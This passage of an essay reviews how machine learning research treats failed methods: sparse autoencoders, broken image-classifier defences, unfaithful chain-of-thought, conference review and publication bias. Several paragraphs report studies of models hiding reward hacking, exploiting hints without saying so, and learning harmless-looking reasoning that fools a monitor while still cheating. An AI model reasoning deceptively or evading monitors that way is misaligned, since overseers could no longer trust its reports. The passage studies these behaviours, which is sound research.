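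The editing test also has a weakness, because an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. The researchers swap feature values so that the model will, for example, place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. In the other two settings, a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama 3 8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53, whether trained or weakened. One weakened SAE reproduced none of the model's activity and still scored 0.485. These ties suggest that none of the SAEs could edit the model much, so they are weak evidence about how trained features compare with random ones.

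The tests on real models undermine the usual scores, but they can't show that an SAE has failed to find a model's concepts. TopK was the exception on artificial data, but weakened TopK SAEs also came close to trained ones on Gemma, and the researchers conclude that TopK's earlier success was a product of the simplified setting. TopK might instead be finding real features in Gemma that the usual scores are too crude to detect.

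### Whether neurons needed untangling

More recent work gives reason to doubt that SAEs are worth training. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits, the chains of components that produce a particular output, using the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers. They found that these neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do. If this result holds widely, SAEs require extra training and introduce reconstruction error to do a job that the model's own neurons can do.

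Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reach a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what an active neuron contributes to the output, whereas earlier researchers mostly looked at what makes it active. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but in both cases it promotes the name "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons respond to many unrelated inputs, but it suggests that the finding was a weaker reason to abandon neurons than researchers had thought.

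Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers, himself included, misread the original evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from an early image model in which almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this view a working hypothesis. Evidence from an image model can't establish how language models work, but it does weaken the claim that researchers must untangle a network before they can study it.

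### Finding things nobody was looking for

Defenders of SAEs concede most of the results on known concepts. They argue that a linear probe can only find what someone already thought to look for, because it needs labelled examples, whereas a researcher can read through an SAE's active features without labelling anything first. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the DeepMind team's change of direction, calls SAEs "pretty great" for generating unexpected hypotheses, although they do worse than simple methods when the researcher already knows the concept. Google DeepMind cites cases where researchers used SAEs to discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, that models plan ahead, and, in one experiment, that a model had a hidden goal which other researchers had trained into it.

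These are real successes, and the experiment with the hidden goal was demanding because the investigators did not know the goal. But this is a list of successes, with no count of failures and often no comparison with another method. Where researchers have made the comparison, the advantage of SAEs has tended to shrink. Kantamneni and colleagues at first found SAEs promising for spotting flaws in datasets. One feature predicted whether sentences were grammatical about as well as the dataset's official labels, many of which were wrong. Simple methods then gave similar results, such as training a linear probe and looking at the texts that activate it most. In *Part 2* of their study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons also help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models, so an SAE for auditing now has an obvious baseline that requires no training.

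Defenders of SAEs also point to better designs. Smith and colleagues were encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to reconstruct the activity by itself. This reduces feature absorption, a fault in which a general feature fails to respond to an example because a more specific feature has taken it over. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not respond to "snake". But the Matryoshka design was one of the three that found few true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Those features were independent of each other, so a design meant for related features had little chance to help. However, it also came last of the four on a second artificial benchmark with related features, so fixing one known fault doesn't guarantee progress towards finding the model's own concepts.

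Researchers at Anthropic have tried to make exploration with SAEs less laborious. The June 2026 edition of their *Circuits Updates* calls SAEs a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour, but notes that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations and that many features concern dull matters such as syntax. The researchers therefore averaged a model's activity over each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one example, the model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's most active features were about digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's top feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

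Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the two kinds of feature and preferred the averaged ones as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. Asked to pick the right turn from ten using only the features, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often contain exact phrases from the text. The test compared only SAEs, so it can't show whether either is useful. A language model could read the conversation and summarise it, and a useful SAE would have to reveal something the summary misses.

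### What the two laboratories did next

DeepMind's team moved away from SAE research because of several negative results, not only its own. Smith and colleagues called their own probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They gave more weight to the number of negative results that others had found at about the same time in probing, steering and unlearning (the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model), and to how few clear successes there were. If SAEs were the advance people had hoped for, they argued, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat the baselines. They concluded that researchers had probably invested too much in SAEs but expected some uses to remain, which fits the team's later release of Gemma Scope 2.

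In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team announced that it had replaced complete reverse-engineering as its main aim with problems where it can measure success on current models. It now recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering and probing, and turning to complex ones only after those fail. One reason for the change was its earlier work on SAEs. The team says it spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error without knowing what level of error would make an SAE useful, and learned far more once it tried practical tasks. It was also disappointed with ambitious interpretability work in general, and newer models showed behaviour, such as awareness of being tested, that earlier ones had been too weak to show.

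Anthropic took longer to change direction and kept more of its SAE work, but it also developed alternatives. In May 2026 it introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activity in words instead of as a list of features. It had also developed the Jacobian lens, which uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model is representing there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an October version of the lens that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Several of these projects, including the SAEs for whole turns and the return to neurons, came from Anthropic's fellowship programme, so they are better evidence of what people at the company were exploring than of its strategy.

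The strategy became clearer in December with *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey writes that the team had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but over the previous year had moved towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate activity into text had become good enough to help monitor models in use, though not to serve as the main defence. The negative results of 2025 do not explain the whole change, because Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to any failed method. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Anthropic needed to explain incidents in which its models had misbehaved.

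### A quick narrowing of claims

DeepMind's team publicly lowered its expectations for SAEs within two years of the 2023 paper that made them popular, whereas English hospitals were still fitting as many stents twelve years after the COURAGE trial. One reason the team changed its view so quickly is that the critics were themselves users of the method. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had helped to develop SAEs and then helped to run the tests that went against them, so they noticed the results at once and had little reason to suspect hostile or incompetent testing. Another reason is that linear probes, which work well and take little compute, could replace SAEs for detecting known concepts.

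The response outside these laboratories is harder to measure. Yearly counts of SAE papers before and after March 2025 would help, but only if someone read each paper to see why it used SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues trained many SAEs to criticise the usual tests, and a simple count would include their paper as continued use. The method has not disappeared, since Shone and Dunlap still listed SAEs among the main foundations of interpretability tools in November 2026.

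The negative results mostly changed what researchers claim SAEs can do. DeepMind's researchers no longer expect current SAEs to recover a model's true concepts, or to beat simple methods at detecting and steering known ones, but they still value SAEs for discovery. Narrowing the claim is a legitimate response to the evidence, and more accurate than declaring the method useless. However, discovery is the hardest use to score, because nobody can list in advance the surprises that a good tool should find. One way around this is to run experiments with hidden goals, in which one group knows the answer and another has to find it. Giving some investigators SAEs and others only neurons, probes and ordinary conversation with the model would show how much the SAEs add.

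## Safety defences and written reasoning after failed tests

As with sparse autoencoders, whether anyone notices that a safety method has failed can depend on the test. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers kept publishing image-classifier defences that had passed a weak test, and others kept showing that these defences failed a stronger one. The field eventually changed the test. Researchers who treat a language model's written reasoning as an explanation of its answer have not agreed on a test, and many still make that claim without testing it.

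### A test that a useless defence can pass

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. In the most studied version, the attacker may change the brightness of each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, and the picture still looks the same to a person. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues noted in *RobustBench* (2020) that researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on the subject.

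What matters for a defence is robust accuracy. This is the share of images x, with correct label y, for which the classifier f satisfies

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255

where δ lists the changes to the pixels on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Nobody can try every δ, so researchers run an attack, a program that searches for one that fools the classifier. If the search succeeds, the image is vulnerable. If it fails, the image may be safe or the search may have been poor. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

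Suppose a classifier gets 95 of 100 images right, but some allowed alteration would fool it on 60 of those 95. Its robust accuracy is 35%. If a defence leaves all 60 weaknesses in place but makes the search for them fail on 55, the measured robust accuracy will be 90%.

A new defence can easily pass existing tests by accident. Most attacks follow the gradient, the same quantity that the simplest saliency maps show, and researchers developed them against older models. The defence may make the gradient a poor guide without removing any weaknesses. A fair test uses an adaptive attack, which is designed specifically for the defence by someone who knows how it works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call a test without one "of very limited utility".

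### Three rounds of re-testing

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten methods for detecting altered images in 2017, and all ten failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed, without mathematical proof, to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven appeared strong because their gradients were unhelpful to an attacker. Six of those seven failed completely and one failed partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) re-tested thirteen defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences, and all thirteen failed.

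These counts don't measure how often defences fail in general. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, picked only one defence for each underlying idea, though they did not pick according to the results. But the third round is the most worrying, because the warnings were well known by then and several designers had tried adaptive attacks on their own defences. Carlini and colleagues had pointed out that people who have worked hard on a defence tend to believe in it, especially after the first attacks fail.

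In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) count over 50 defences from leading venues that failed when re-tested. They add that the re-tests often used standard attacks available when the defence was published, so a lack of tools can't fully explain why the original tests missed the failures.

The main defence that still worked in the 2018 re-test was adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier on altered images until it labels them correctly. Even the best version labelled only 47% of altered images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

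### Changing the test

Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 guidelines partly because researchers were building new defences on broken ones. They advised that if a paper claimed 99% accuracy under attack and a later paper reduced that to 80%, everyone should then report 80%. Carlini and Wagner also regretted part of their 2017 paper, where they had included an attacker unaware of the defence just to show that some defences failed even then. They asked researchers not to cite the paper in support of such a weak test.

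Under the guidelines, designers should also release their code and trained models. This matters because Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as testing them.

Croce and colleagues went further and ran the main test themselves instead of leaving it to the designers. An earlier website had relied on volunteers to submit re-tests, but too few did. On their public leaderboard, RobustBench, Croce and colleagues run the same four attacks on every model and show the result beside the lowest figure that anyone else has found. They had evaluated more than 120 models by 2021, and almost all scored lower than in the original papers. They exclude some designs that standard attacks cannot test reliably, such as classifiers that behave randomly. This could exclude a good idea, but they preferred a reliable ranking to an inclusive one.

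The correction seems to have influenced peer review. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) describes two rejected papers. Reviewers rejected one, an ICLR 2020 submission, as another version of the gradient problem, and a reviewer told the designers of the other to follow the guidelines. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the stricter standard with greatly reducing the number of poor defences that attract attention. Neither work counts defences before and after the standard changed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

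Meanwhile, adversarial training improved. By March 2021 the best model on the leaderboard correctly classified about 67% of altered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 47% in the 2018 re-test, although the two tests used different attacks. However, *VanillaBench* (2026), which calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind, finds that robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images.

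A stricter test can also become a weak one. Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of misleading gradients and cautioned that the list might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers had begun to treat a defence with none of the signs as sound. The leaderboard's attacks can also miss weaknesses. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), the standard attacks succeeded at most 52% of the time on one dataset, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 85%.

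Defences for language models have repeated part of the pattern. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original evaluations overestimated the robustness of some defences.

### Reasoning that omits what drove the answer

Many language models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length because it improves answers to hard problems. The steps also read like an explanation, but they are faithful only if they report what determined the answer.

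Researchers can test whether a chain of thought is faithful by asking the model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues used a subtler cue, arranging multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

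Newer models trained specifically on reasoning also often fail to mention what changed their answers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two such models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) notes that unfaithful reasoning in that study tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. It also notes that when training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, which suggests that reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to catch cheating.

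Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting artificial hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary benchmark questions. A model might answer yes to two questions when yes cannot be correct for both, and give a different line of reasoning for each. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. In another case that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It combined a rough estimate with something like a memorised table, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits as taught in school.

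### How many papers still treat it as an explanation

Barez and colleagues wanted to know whether any of this had changed what researchers claim. They searched the preprint server arXiv for papers of at least eight pages whose abstracts mention chain of thought, and took the 1,000 most recent, which dated from April 2024 to June 2025. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort the papers using the four most relevant passages from each.

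In 24.4% of the papers, researchers built chain of thought into a model or dataset and presented it as a source of interpretability. In another 3.4%, they called it interpretable but did not build it into their own system in this way. The two groups made up between 17% and 37% of each month's papers, with no clear decline. The claim was more common in fields where mistakes can hurt people. It appeared in 17 of 27 papers on autonomous vehicles and 16 of 42 on medicine.

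The instructions to GPT-4o were leading. They began by stating that chain of thought is not interpretable and that some papers "still" say it is, which could have encouraged the model to find such claims where there were none. But when Barez and colleagues classified the latest 100 papers by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 83% and found a false positive rate of 5%, which suggests that the wording had little effect. Most of the disagreements were not false positives and may include claims that GPT-4o missed, so the true share could be higher than 24.4%.

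The figure also does not separate researchers who called their system interpretable and tested that claim from those who never tested it. Only the second group matters here, and nobody has counted it.

### When imperfect reasoning is still evidence

Barez and colleagues object to treating a chain of thought as sufficient evidence of how a model reached its answer, but they don't want people to stop reading chains of thought. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist had already complained that people were jumping from "not always faithful" to "not worth reading".

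One good reason to read a model's written reasoning is that a model that can't solve a hard problem in one go may have to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which Baker and colleagues caught models cheating on tasks by using a monitor that read their reasoning. But when the researchers also trained the models to produce reasoning that the monitor would approve of, the models learned to write harmless-looking steps and cheat anyway.

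Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026), criticise the hint test. A short text can't list everything that affected a huge calculation, so a chain of thought may leave out a hint and still describe other real causes. Many of the chains that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness, and in some models more than half did. This is a fair objection to calling such text false, but it is less reassuring for someone who reads the reasoning to find out whether a model cheated, because the omitted cause is then the one they need.

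Young's 2026 results help show when reading a model's reasoning is worthwhile. He tested the six kinds of hint on 12 models with publicly available weights. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. This rate depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. It also varied by hint, averaging only 53.9% for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. A simpler keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so someone who reads only the final answers misses most of them.

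These percentages are not closely comparable with Anthropic's, because the result depends on who judges what counts as an acknowledgement. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. For one model, two of the methods differed by 30.6 percentage points.

On this evidence, a mention of a hint or shortcut in a model's written reasoning is a good reason to investigate, but if the reasoning mentions neither, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't use one. A failed attack on an image classifier is likewise weak evidence that the classifier is robust, because inputs that fool it may still exist.

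### How a weak test keeps a refuted idea going

Each refutation of an image defence applied to a particular method, so the designer of the next defence could truthfully say that nobody had refuted it, run the usual attacks and publish a high score. The usual attacks were a weak test, and relying on them probably also favoured ineffective defences. Confusing a standard attack is easier than removing a classifier's weaknesses, so a researcher who tries many designs and keeps the highest scorer will often keep one that confuses the attack.

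A weak test of written reasoning is whether it looks like good reasoning. Barez and colleagues found that researchers often call a system interpretable because its output resembles human reasoning, much as some users still judge heat maps by eye after the randomisation tests. Any fluent model can pass this test, and models that write better pass more easily, whether or not their written reasoning is more faithful. A researcher with a new model can also dismiss the 2023 results as evidence only about GPT-3.5.

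This test will be harder to replace than the one for image defences was. Everyone who worked on those defences accepted robust accuracy as the goal, and a single altered image that fooled the classifier was proof of a weakness. Researchers who study written reasoning disagree about whether leaving out a hint counts as a failure, and their scoring methods give different results for whether a model has left one out. Without waiting for them to settle this, someone who wants to call a new system interpretable can plant hints in its questions, publish the reasoning along with the scores, and say how they decided what counted as a mention.

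## How machine learning conferences handle refutations

Machine learning conferences publish refutations, even harsh ones. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke most of the image defences they had taken from one leading conference, and another leading conference published their results the same year. But conferences have few ways to correct papers they have already accepted, and when one created a category for negative results in 2026, it set a high bar for acceptance.

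Machine-learning researchers generally prefer conferences to journals because conferences review papers faster and reach more readers. Three of the most prestigious conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and ICLR. ICLR had accepted the papers proposing the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke.

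### What reviewers do and what they reward

A paper for the main track of NeurIPS may have nine pages of text and figures, plus references and appendices. Authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. Under the 2026 calendar, reviewers had about four weeks. An area chair, who oversees a group of papers, then summarises the reviews, and the authors can reply but cannot revise the paper. After more discussion, the area chair proposes a decision and goes through it with a more senior colleague. The NeurIPS handbook does not require reviewers to read the supplementary material or run the authors' code, so a reviewer may judge an experiment from its description alone.

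Reviewers have little time to repeat a paper's experiments. In its retrospective on the 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, a little over four reviews per reviewer. It accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% of submissions. ICLR and ICML both warn reviewers that their own papers may be rejected if they neglect their reviews. These warnings may make reviews more punctual, but they don't give reviewers more time.

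The ICLR 2027 organisers describe reviewing as two judgements, one of correctness and one of significance. They consider correctness mostly objective, though checking it can take a huge amount of work. They call significance, meaning whether a finding is new, unexpected and important, "entirely subjective".

These criteria don't exclude refutations. ICLR tells reviewers that a paper does not need record-breaking results if it contributes new knowledge, and NeurIPS accepts that a fresh evaluation of an existing method can be original. But the examples of originality tend to be constructive. In 2025 ICML told reviewers that originality might come from combining ideas creatively, applying them in a new domain or removing restrictive assumptions from a theory, none of which describes showing that a popular method doesn't work.

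For 2026, NeurIPS asked authors to label each main-track paper as one of five types, including "Negative Results". NeurIPS (2026) warns that the bar for significance and originality is high for this type. Under the reviewing guidelines, authors must support the result with deeper analysis or a proof, not just report that an experiment failed. The result must also change how researchers approach an important question and be surprising, which the guidelines define as running counter to "a popularly held understanding". Authors do not have to offer a remedy.

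The organisers give two older papers as examples to follow. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a risk score cannot meet several standards of fairness at once. Zhang and colleagues showed that the usual explanations of why models work on new data could not account for deep learning. Both papers overturned a general belief, but a refutation usually concerns a particular method or paper.

The randomisation tests of saliency maps would probably have met this standard, since Adebayo and colleagues surprised many users of the maps and worked out why an untrained network can outline objects. A plain report that sparse autoencoders perform worse than a linear probe on another task would probably not. The demand for surprise especially disadvantages repeated findings. Nobody is surprised by the third or fourth independent failure, but Smith and colleagues at DeepMind changed direction largely because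 so many failures had accumulated.

### After a paper is accepted

NeurIPS authors can make minor changes to their papers for a short time after the conference. The organisers may later revoke a paper's published status if the authors broke the code of ethics or if none of them came to present it. The handbook does not list honest scientific error as a reason for revocation.

Journals have permanent editors who can retract or correct a paper. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) write that the big machine-learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove a clearly flawed paper, and no routine way for authors or anyone else to attach an erratum. Nobody can compel authors to withdraw a paper after acceptance, and authors seldom volunteer, even when they admit a mistake. This account is based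 on the 2025 rules, but the 2026 NeurIPS handbook does not seem to fill these gaps.

ICLR allows more public objection than the other conferences. Anyone can comment on a submission during the review period, and even rejected papers stay online with their authors' names. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that few people see these comments and that they have little influence. They cite an ICLR 2025 submission whose authors, Schaeffer said in a comment, had deliberately left out contradictory evidence. The area chair rejected the paper, but someone overruled the decision and the conference gave the paper a prominent slot. This is one side's account of a dispute. The rejection suggests that the area chair may have taken the comment seriously, so it may have had more influence than Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge.

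Conferences have trouble even with errors that nobody disputes. According to *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a sarcastically titled post on Andrew Gelman's blog, an independent analysis found that at least 53 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers cited works that do not exist. Such errors are easy to check, but computer scientists still disagreed about whether conferences should retract the papers or let the authors correct them.

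### Three corrections that were easy to miss

One of Schaeffer and colleagues' examples concerns an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. An optimiser has its own settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Researchers compare two optimisers by training the same model with each. If a researcher carefully tunes the new optimiser but leaves the standard one on poor settings, the new one can score higher even if it is no better.

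Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of an optimiser that Liu and colleagues published in 2024. A researcher called Jordan found that Liu and colleagues had tuned the standard optimiser badly. Jordan explained the problem on Twitter but never wrote it up, saying that the research community would not value such a publication.

Reviewers are supposed to look for this kind of fault. ICLR's guide for reviewers includes an example review that objects to a comparison because every method used the same step size, which may have suited only the proposed method. But a reviewer can only raise the suspicion. Someone has to retrain the models with better settings to confirm it, which a critic may do months later. By then the paper has been published, and a reader who finds it through a literature search may never see the critic's tweets. Jordan didn't submit a paper, so he may have been wrong about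 how reviewers would respond.

In another example, the critic did publish. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued in "Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, They are Features" that altered images fool classifiers because classifiers rely on predictive patterns that people can't see. Nakkiran replied with "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too" in *Distill*, a peer-reviewed online journal. The reply has about 2% as many citations as the original. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this gap to the low visibility of such outlets.

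The outlet may not be the main cause, because comments in the *American Economic Review* also get far fewer citations than the papers they criticise, although both appear in the same journal. The "Too" in Nakkiran's title suggests a qualification more than a refutation, so a researcher could accept his argument and still have good reason to cite Ilyas and colleagues. The 2% would be stronger evidence if someone had read the citing papers, as Hardwicke and colleagues did in psychology, and counted how many relied on the part that Nakkiran disputed.

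The 2014 paper that introduced Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has since said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced, but readers have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on anecdotes and personal experience, because there is little peer-reviewed evidence about what happens to criticism after publication. They add that most of their anecdotes probably have another side. Members of the team were also the critics in several of their cases, including a dispute over whether AI systems trained on AI-generated data inevitably deteriorate. The paper is therefore good evidence that the rules have gaps, but it can't show how many errors get through them.

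Their examples also include successes. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than 16 prominent papers on deep reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, and concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their designers had claimed. NeurIPS published the critique and gave it an award, although some of the papers it re-examined were six years old.

### What a filter on negative results does to belief

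If researchers publish most of their positive results and few of their negative ones, a false claim can look well supported even when every published study is honest. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) calculates how strong the bias has to be for this to happen.

In their model, researchers test a single claim repeatedly. Readers see only the published results and update their belief in the claim after each one by the rules of probability. They don't know that the published results are a biased selection, so they don't correct for the bias.

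Suppose each study has a 5% chance of a positive result if the claim is false, and an 80% chance if it is true (its power). Belief is easiest to follow as odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each published result multiplies the odds by how much likelier that result is under a true claim than under a false one:

positive result: 0.80 / 0.05 = 16

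negative result: 0.20 / 0.95 ≈ 0.21

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A positive result adds ln 16 ≈ 2.77 to the log-odds, and a negative one subtracts about 1.56. If p is the share of published results that are positive, the average change per published study is

2.77p − 1.56(1 − p)

Suppose the claim is false and researchers test it in 1,000 studies. On average, 50 give a positive result by chance and 950 a negative one. All 50 positive results are published, and the table shows what happens as fewer of the negative ones are published.

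| Share of negative results published | Positive results in print | Negative results in print | Average change in log-odds per published study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 50 | 950 | −1.34 |
| One in 5 | 50 | 190 | −0.66 |
| One in 10 | 50 | 95 | −0.065 |
| One in 25 | 50 | 38 | +0.90 |

It takes 50 × 2.77 / 1.56 ≈ 89 published negative results, or about 9.4% of the 950, to cancel the 50 positive ones. If a smaller share is published, each further study tends to make readers more confident of the false claim.

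Even just above the break-even point, the literature corrects itself very slowly. If researchers publish everything, a reader who starts at even odds needs about five published studies, on average, to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against the claim. If researchers publish only a tenth of their negative results, the reader needs more than 100. Luck also matters much more in that case, because one chance positive result cancels the average progress of about 43 published studies. By a rough calculation from the same figures, readers who make up their minds once they are 99.9% sure either way would then accept the false claim a little over 40% of the time, compared with at most about one time in 1,000 if researchers published everything.

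Demanding stronger evidence does not solve the problem, because below the break-even point, readers who wait for more studies collect more misleading ones. Nissen and colleagues found that stricter standards sometimes made a false claim more likely to be accepted. True claims were likely to be accepted in almost all conditions, so publishing more negative results is unlikely to get a true claim rejected.

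The model assumes that all studies have the same error rates and readers know them, that positive results are always published, that negative results have a fixed chance of being published, and that readers give every study equal weight. In practice, one large, careful refutation can rightly outweigh ten small positive studies, so the model may be too pessimistic about fields where people read critically.

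A 5% false-positive rate may be too optimistic for machine learning. Many papers in the field compare scores without a statistical test, and a badly tuned baseline can produce a positive result far more than 5% of the time. Nissen and colleagues also considered studies whose real false-positive rate is higher than readers assume. If the real rate is 25% and readers still assume 5%, 1,000 studies of a false claim give 250 positive results and 750 negative ones. About 445 of the negative results must then be published to cancel the positive ones, which raises the break-even share from 9.4% to 59%.

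The best evidence on how strongly publication filters out negative results comes from medicine, where drug companies have to register their trials. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of 74 antidepressant studies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers published 37 of the 38 positive studies. Of the 24 negative studies, they published three as negative and five as if they were positive. Machine learning has no such register, so nobody can do the same calculation for it.

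The model also partly supports the NeurIPS demand for surprise. In one version, negative results become easier to publish as belief in a claim grows, because they contradict what people expect, and readers accept far fewer false claims as a result. Reviewers who favour surprising negative results may have a similar effect by accepting evidence against the methods people trust most. The benefit is smaller if they also reject sound negative results that nobody can yet explain.

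### Where researchers publish negative results

The longest-running outlet for refutations is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. Joelle Pineau started it at ICLR in 2018 as an experiment in which volunteers picked a published paper, tried to reproduce it and reported the results. University teachers built courses around it, including one at the University of Amsterdam. The organisers found that volunteers learned more when they tested specific claims and tried them in new settings than when they simply passed or failed a paper.

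It was difficult to get researchers to put serious effort into work that proposes nothing new, so the organisers of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge kept increasing the rewards for it, according to *MLRC 2026*, NeurIPS's announcement of the latest edition. In 2023 they began publishing papers through *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a respected journal that reviews submissions year-round. They held their own conference at Princeton in 2025, and the challenge became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. The organisers say that a careful failure to reproduce a result is "as valuable" as a confirmation.

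NeurIPS accepted 16 papers for the track, to be presented in Sydney in December 2026. All of them first had to pass review at TMLR, and they belong to TMLR's proceedings, not those of NeurIPS. This is a very small number compared with the 5,355 papers that ICLR accepted in the same year. The organisers have not published how many of the 16 contradict the original paper, or whether anyone stopped using a method as a result.

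TMLR invites reproducibility studies throughout the year and gives some of them a special certificate. It announced two such certificates in one week of May 2026. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher, Kirsch, who chose TMLR because of this policy but still had to argue hard against reviewers who were indifferent to the paper being criticized.

Workshops are easier to get into than conferences. Since 2020, researchers have run one workshop series called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" and another on negative results in language processing. Both let people describe good ideas that failed, but a workshop paper has much less authority than a conference paper. In a sample rejection in ICLR's reviewer guide, the reviewer criticizes a submission for relying on a workshop paper whose conference version ICLR had turned down. The reviewer calls the workshop paper "not work to build upon",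 partly because earlier reviewers had found serious problems.

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind posted their sparse autoencoder results on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They explained that the findings had not seemed a good fit for a paper but might still be useful to others. In a post, they could include small experiments that a reviewer might have asked them to expand or cut, and could say plainly that the team was moving away from this research. A conference paper has no natural place for such a decision, although it may matter more to other users of the method than any single score.

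A post has drawbacks as an official record because no independent reviewer has to approve it and other authors have less obligation to mention it. ICLR's 2026 guide excuses authors for not knowing about work that has not appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, including papers available only as preprints. An author could therefore ignore the DeepMind post in an ICLR submission on sparse autoencoders without breaking any rule. Under the NeurIPS handbook, which is stricter about preprints, authors should take them into account as they would published papers.

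### The proposal for a refutations track

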